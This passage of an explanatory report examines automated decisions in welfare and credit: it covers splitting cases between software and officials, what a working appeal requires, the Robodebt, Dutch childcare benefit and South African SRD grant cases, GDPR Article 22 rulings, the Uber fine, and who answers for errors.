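| Software decides routine claims, official decides unusual ones | 686 | 255 | 941 |

Having the software decide routine claims and the official decide unusual ones works better than either deciding alone. It gives the official more than three times as long for each unusual claim and prevents the official from overturning the software's correct decisions on routine ones.

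Direct evidence for this approach is promising but limited. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, those teams did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labour did better than teams without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

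How much an agency gains depends on how good its software is. The 2024 draft of the Dane County paper found that the best rule was for judges to follow the score only when a defendant had fairly high risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, plus a warning for violence. Even on the least favourable assumption, this rule would have reduced errors, but only by about 4 per 1,000 cases. In Rambachan's simulation for New York, letting a stronger algorithm decide the cases at both extremes of risk produced improvements of up to 20%.

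Somebody also has to decide which cases are routine, and a file may look routine because the important fact is missing. The amputee whose form recorded no foot problems would have gone straight to the software. An agency can limit such mistakes by sending a random sample of supposedly routine cases to officials who don't see the software's answer. If the officials investigate those cases thoroughly, the agency also learns how often the software is wrong, and the officials stay in practice.

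The division of work between software and people can depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as the difficulty of the decision. A benefits agency could let software approve claims but leave every refusal to an official, because a wrong refusal may leave a family without money, which is a more serious harm than the agency's loss from a wrong approval. The official would need enough time and information to reach an independent decision, or refusals would become automatic in practice.

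### What a reviewer can fix

Human review usually means that a person signs off every recommendation, and in that form it is a weak answer to both the epistemological and the democratic objections. Answering the epistemological objection requires a reviewer who has relevant information that the software lacks and who overrides the software mainly for that reason. The hotline workers seem to have done this, but most of the bail judges did not. Requiring an official to approve each decision doesn't give them any more information, though a smaller caseload and time to phone the claimant might.

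Review does somewhat more for democracy, because an official with legal authority can reject a recommendation and consider values that the designers left out. Virginia's judges did this for young defendants. But the same discretion let them deny alternative punishments to most of the people for whom the tool recommended them, which undermined a policy that the legislature had adopted to reduce imprisonment. Voters had little way of knowing whether judges were correcting the policy or undermining it.

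An official who follows an opaque score can't explain the decision any better than the explanation the software provides. A person who reviews individual cases also can't change the system's objective or threshold, which affect every case. A Dane County judge could give a signature bond to a defendant for whom the software recommended cash bail, but the software would still recommend cash bail for the next defendant with the same scores.

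## How people challenge automated decisions and who answers for errors

An official who reviews software's output usually works from the same file the software used, before the person affected has heard of any decision. An appeal comes after the decision and lets that person take part. The amputee whose form recorded no foot problems could have corrected the mistake in one sentence if someone with the power to change the decision had been listening.

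Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. It is relevant to both the epistemological and the democratic objections. An appeal can bring in facts missing from the data, and it makes an authority answer to the person it has decided about, but many automated systems offer appeals that do neither.

### What a working appeal needs

Suppose a benefits agency's software stops a woman's payments because a tax database still lists her as a hotel worker, although she left the hotel in March. To get her money back, she needs:

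- notice that the agency has stopped her payments, that software made the decision, and how long she has to object
- reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "tax records show you working at a hotel in May"
- access to the data, so that she can see which record is wrong
- a reviewer who will accept new evidence, such as a letter from the hotel, and who can change the result
- a remedy, which means back payment and a corrected record, or the software may stop her payments again next month

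Each of these helps little without the others. A full explanation doesn't help her if the reviewer may look only at the database, and even a sympathetic reviewer can't help if nobody tells her she can appeal. Much also depends on who has to prove what, and on whether payments continue until the hearing. Someone with no other income may not be able to wait a year for a hearing, even if she is sure to win.

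### Why appeals use up part of the savings

Suppose an agency handles a million claims a year. Processing a claim costs €20 with an official and €1 with software, so automation saves €19 million. The software rejects 200,000 claims, a quarter of the rejected claimants appeal, and a proper appeal costs €150. The appeals cost €7.5 million, about two-fifths of the saving.

More accurate software reduces this cost because fewer people have reason to appeal. An agency can also reduce it by making appeals slow, confusing or pointless, and its accounts will look better. If 30,000 of the refusals are wrong and each claimant should have received €2,000, the agency keeps €60 million that it owed, three times what it saved on staff. It also loses its best source of information about the software's mistakes, because a low number of appeals may mean that the decisions are good or that people have given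 up.

Chatbots may push the cost up again by making it easier to write an appeal. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Some of that extra work will come from hopeless complaints, and some from people with a good case who previously couldn't put it into words.

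### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared tax office records of how much each employer had paid each person with the earnings that people had reported every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency. When the totals differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If the person didn't answer or couldn't produce old payslips, the software spread the pay evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. This made correct reports by people with irregular work look false.

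Centrelink had compared the same records for years, but its staff used to check doubtful cases before demanding money, such as by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to do this checking themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. Centrelink had opened about 20,000 reviews a year under the old method, and at the peak of Robodebt it opened about that many a week.

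Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. Each successful appeal corrected only that person's debt, and the government kept averaging. It didn't challenge the rulings in court, where it might have lost in public. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them.

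The rule ended only after Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund the government had taken, sued in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. The government refunded the money and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

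Robodebt applied a fixed rule to tax data, without prediction or machine learning. The data were mostly accurate, but they covered a year, while the law assessed benefits by the fortnight. The fault lay in the rule and in the officials and ministers who kept it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan might be unlawful. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and described how such warnings went unheeded.

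### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a learned model. The tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the authority began in 2013 to score applications with a model trained on past applications to predict which ones were likely to contain errors. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show why a score was high. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used.

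The authority's next decisions had little to do with software. It read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €12,000 in a year, owed €1,000 towards the childcare bill and could prove paying only €800, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. It also refused payment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. These decisions affected tens of thousands of families, and many fell into lasting debt.

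Parents in the scandal had a formal right to appeal, and many used it, although Narayanan cites the case as an example of accusing people of welfare fraud without the opportunity to appeal. They lost because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had full power to change the result but for years accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading, until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages with most of the text blacked out. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month, and each recognised victim became entitled to at least €30,000.

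The prediction helped determine who came under suspicion, and it singled out foreigners. The harsh penalties came from the rule and from the officials and judges who applied it. A perfectly accurate model that ignored nationality would have spared some families, but the authority would still have taken back a year's benefit from others over a missing signature.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

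In South Africa, the software itself decided claims for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income. About 8 million people receive the grant of R370 (about US$23) a month, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court over how it chose recipients.

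From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software checked each applicant against the government's tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population databases. The applicant's bank then added up the month's deposits, and the software refused anyone who had received more than the income limit, which later became R624. If the bank's result differed from the databases, the bank's result counted. An applicant whose sister sent R700 to buy shoes for the sister's child would have lost the grant for that month.

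Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and the government expected applicants to get them corrected. Nobody has a firm figure for how many people the outdated data excluded. The campaigners relied on a 2021 report that put wrongful rejections at 35%, but its researchers inferred that figure from the age of the unemployment data and did not check individual cases.

An applicant could appeal online but could not submit new evidence, such as proof that the R700 was for a niece's shoes. At the later appeal hearing, the campaigners' lawyer said that people lodged a million appeals a month and that 99% failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). An appeal that looks at the same data again will usually reach the same answer, even if the data are wrong, so the failure rate does not show whether nearly all the original decisions were right.

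In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of the system unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Judge Twala (2025) held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, so a single gift doesn't count. He struck down the database and bank checks, ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, and deleted the word "not" from the regulation on new evidence in appeals. The government, which had already conceded that its appeal process was too narrow, had to explain how it would pay the 10% to 15% of successful applicants who received nothing in a given month.

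Twala also found that the checks were meant to keep eligible people out and save money. The government accepted that about 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but budgeted for 10.5 million. It says the checks prevent fraud. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, links the new online process to a fall in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million. The software can't account for the whole fall, because the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. A court settlement later raised it to R624.

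The High Court gave the government leave to appeal, as allAfrica reported, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November. In *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Damons (2026) reports that one judge questioned an online-only process for people too poor to own a phone. The Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, but that figure covers expanding the grant, not reviewing refusals properly.

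The government's best argument was scale. Its lawyer said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never replace it. At 20 minutes per person, handling 15 million people would take about 31,000 full-time officials, while a million appeals would take about 2,100. That is still expensive, but an agency can automate first decisions without automating appeals. The number of appeals should also fall once the software stops counting gifts as income.

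The fault lay in old data and a crude fixed rule and, if Twala is right about the motive, in officials who wanted fewer people to qualify. No forecast was involved here either, and a law that regulated only machine learning would not have covered this system or Robodebt.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers simple rules as well as learned models. As Rijo explains, Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan. Europe's data protection authorities have said since 2017 that the article still applies when human review is only a token step. They also read it as a prohibition, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody complains.

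The article allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must provide its own suitable safeguards. Governments usually rely on this third exception, so how well a benefits claimant can appeal depends heavily on national legislation.

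In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a lender could seemingly avoid Article 22 by buying its scores elsewhere. In the case before the court, a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision, but the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

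It may be hard to prove that someone draws strongly on a score. In the Dane County trial, judges usually made the same choice as the software even when they hadn't seen its recommendation. A bank could likewise agree with nearly every score and say that its staff would have decided the same way. A court would have to look at what the bank decides when the score is bad and the rest of the file is good.

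In another case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. This matters because software can generate plausible explanations that don't match how it reached a decision. A page of formulas would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

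Together, the rulings entitle an applicant to reasons and some access to the data, and they identify the credit agency as a party that must provide them, but they don't ensure that the reviewer is competent.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The package now goes into negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applies.

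### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, for instance because they seemed to take detours to raise the fare. The authority found that the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

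Uber disputes this and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other years and all the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, during which drivers couldn't earn through the app.

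The law can be slow to help the people affected. In this case, more than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights group in 2020, and the decision came six years later. The large fine gives other companies a strong reason to put a person in charge of such decisions, but it doesn't repay the drivers. A Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation.

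### When an official signs the decision

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, its law has generally allowed significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards in the new Article 22C. An organisation must tell people about the decision, hear their side of the case, let them challenge the outcome and bring in a human if they ask for one. On paper, these rights cover most of what an appeal needs.

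These safeguards stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if software strongly influences it. For example, a fraud score might lead an agency to stop someone's benefit. Article 22C should apply if an official approves the stop after a glance, but it doesn't if the official spends 20 minutes on the file and then follows the score. The claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal under benefits law, but may never learn that there was a score to dispute. Experiments often find that reviewers fail to correct software, so meaningful involvement is a weak reason to withdraw the safeguards.

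Huq thinks an older rule can fill some of the gap. In a 1976 case, the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had ordered Tameside council to reorganise its schools. The minister believed the council couldn't select grammar school pupils in time without teachers' help, but hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether this was true. Under the ruling, officials must obtain the information they need to decide rationally. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on software should ask whether the software is suitable and reliable, as well as whether the facts of the case are right.

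This duty would be useful because it would force someone to ask how often a fraud score is wrong before using it. But courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights, while Huq thinks the existing test can adapt. Either way, a claimant would have to go to court to enforce the duty, which would be hard for someone who has just lost a benefit.

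Other reforms are arriving slowly. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on high-risk systems, including some that determine access to benefits and credit, but an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. In Australia, the royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear path to review, plain explanations, and rules and algorithms open to outside experts. An Australian privacy law passed in 2024 requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they automate. This tells people that software may be involved but gives them no new way to appeal. A new tribunal that opened in October 2024 may help more, since it has a panel for cases that raise wider issues. That could make it harder for a government to keep losing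 cases over the same rule without attracting attention.

### Who answers for an error

In law, a public authority usually remains responsible for its decisions, whatever software it used. A lawyer for the Global Center on AI Governance, which advised the South African appeal court as an outside party, argued that a decision "does not escape legal scrutiny because a machine produced it". The SCHUFA ruling applies similar reasoning to companies that sell scores.

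It is harder to make the people responsible face consequences. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt refunds and compensation. Almost five years after the scheme ended, an inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The Dutch government resigned two months before a scheduled election, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office after his party won it.

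People also tend to blame whoever is closest to the case. A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal can answer for misreading the file, but not for a rule that counts gifts as income. Whoever chose that rule, or had the power to change it and didn't, should answer for it. This requires a named official who approves each rule and threshold and receives the results of appeals. Without one, hundreds of claimants can win appeals on the same point, and nobody in the agency is responsible for noticing the pattern.

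### Correcting every case at once

Defenders of automation have a good reply to these cases, which is that software leaves a record of what it did, and correcting it once corrects it everywhere. If a rule wrongly refuses 10,000 people, an agency can search its records for everyone the rule affected, apply the corrected rule and pay them, including those who never appealed. If 50 officials had each misjudged 200 claims without recording their reasons, nobody could find the 10,000 people affected. Robodebt supports this reply, because once the government gave in, it could identify the debts that relied on averaging and refund hundreds of thousands of people.

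The same uniformity also spread the error to all of them. Fifty officials would probably not all have made the same mistake, and some would have telephoned the employer. The record also contains only what the system took in. A bank statement shows that R700 arrived but not whose money it was, so an agency can't fix every wrong refusal by running a better rule on old data. It will have to ask some people whose money it was.

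Software isn't always easy to change, either. The South African government argued in court that payments would stop if judges ordered a different method of checking income, because it would have to redesign the programme. Australia could have stopped averaging in 2017 but continued for more than two years. Changing a written policy can also correct many human decisions at once. When the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in 2019, the change applied to every parent's case, whether or not software had selected it.

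The advantage is therefore real, but it helps only if someone uses it. When 300 of the 10,000 people appeal and win, an agency can pay those 300 and leave the rule unchanged, as Australia did. It would be better to require the agency to look for the other 9,700 as soon as an appeal exposes the fault, and to pay them without waiting for them to ask.
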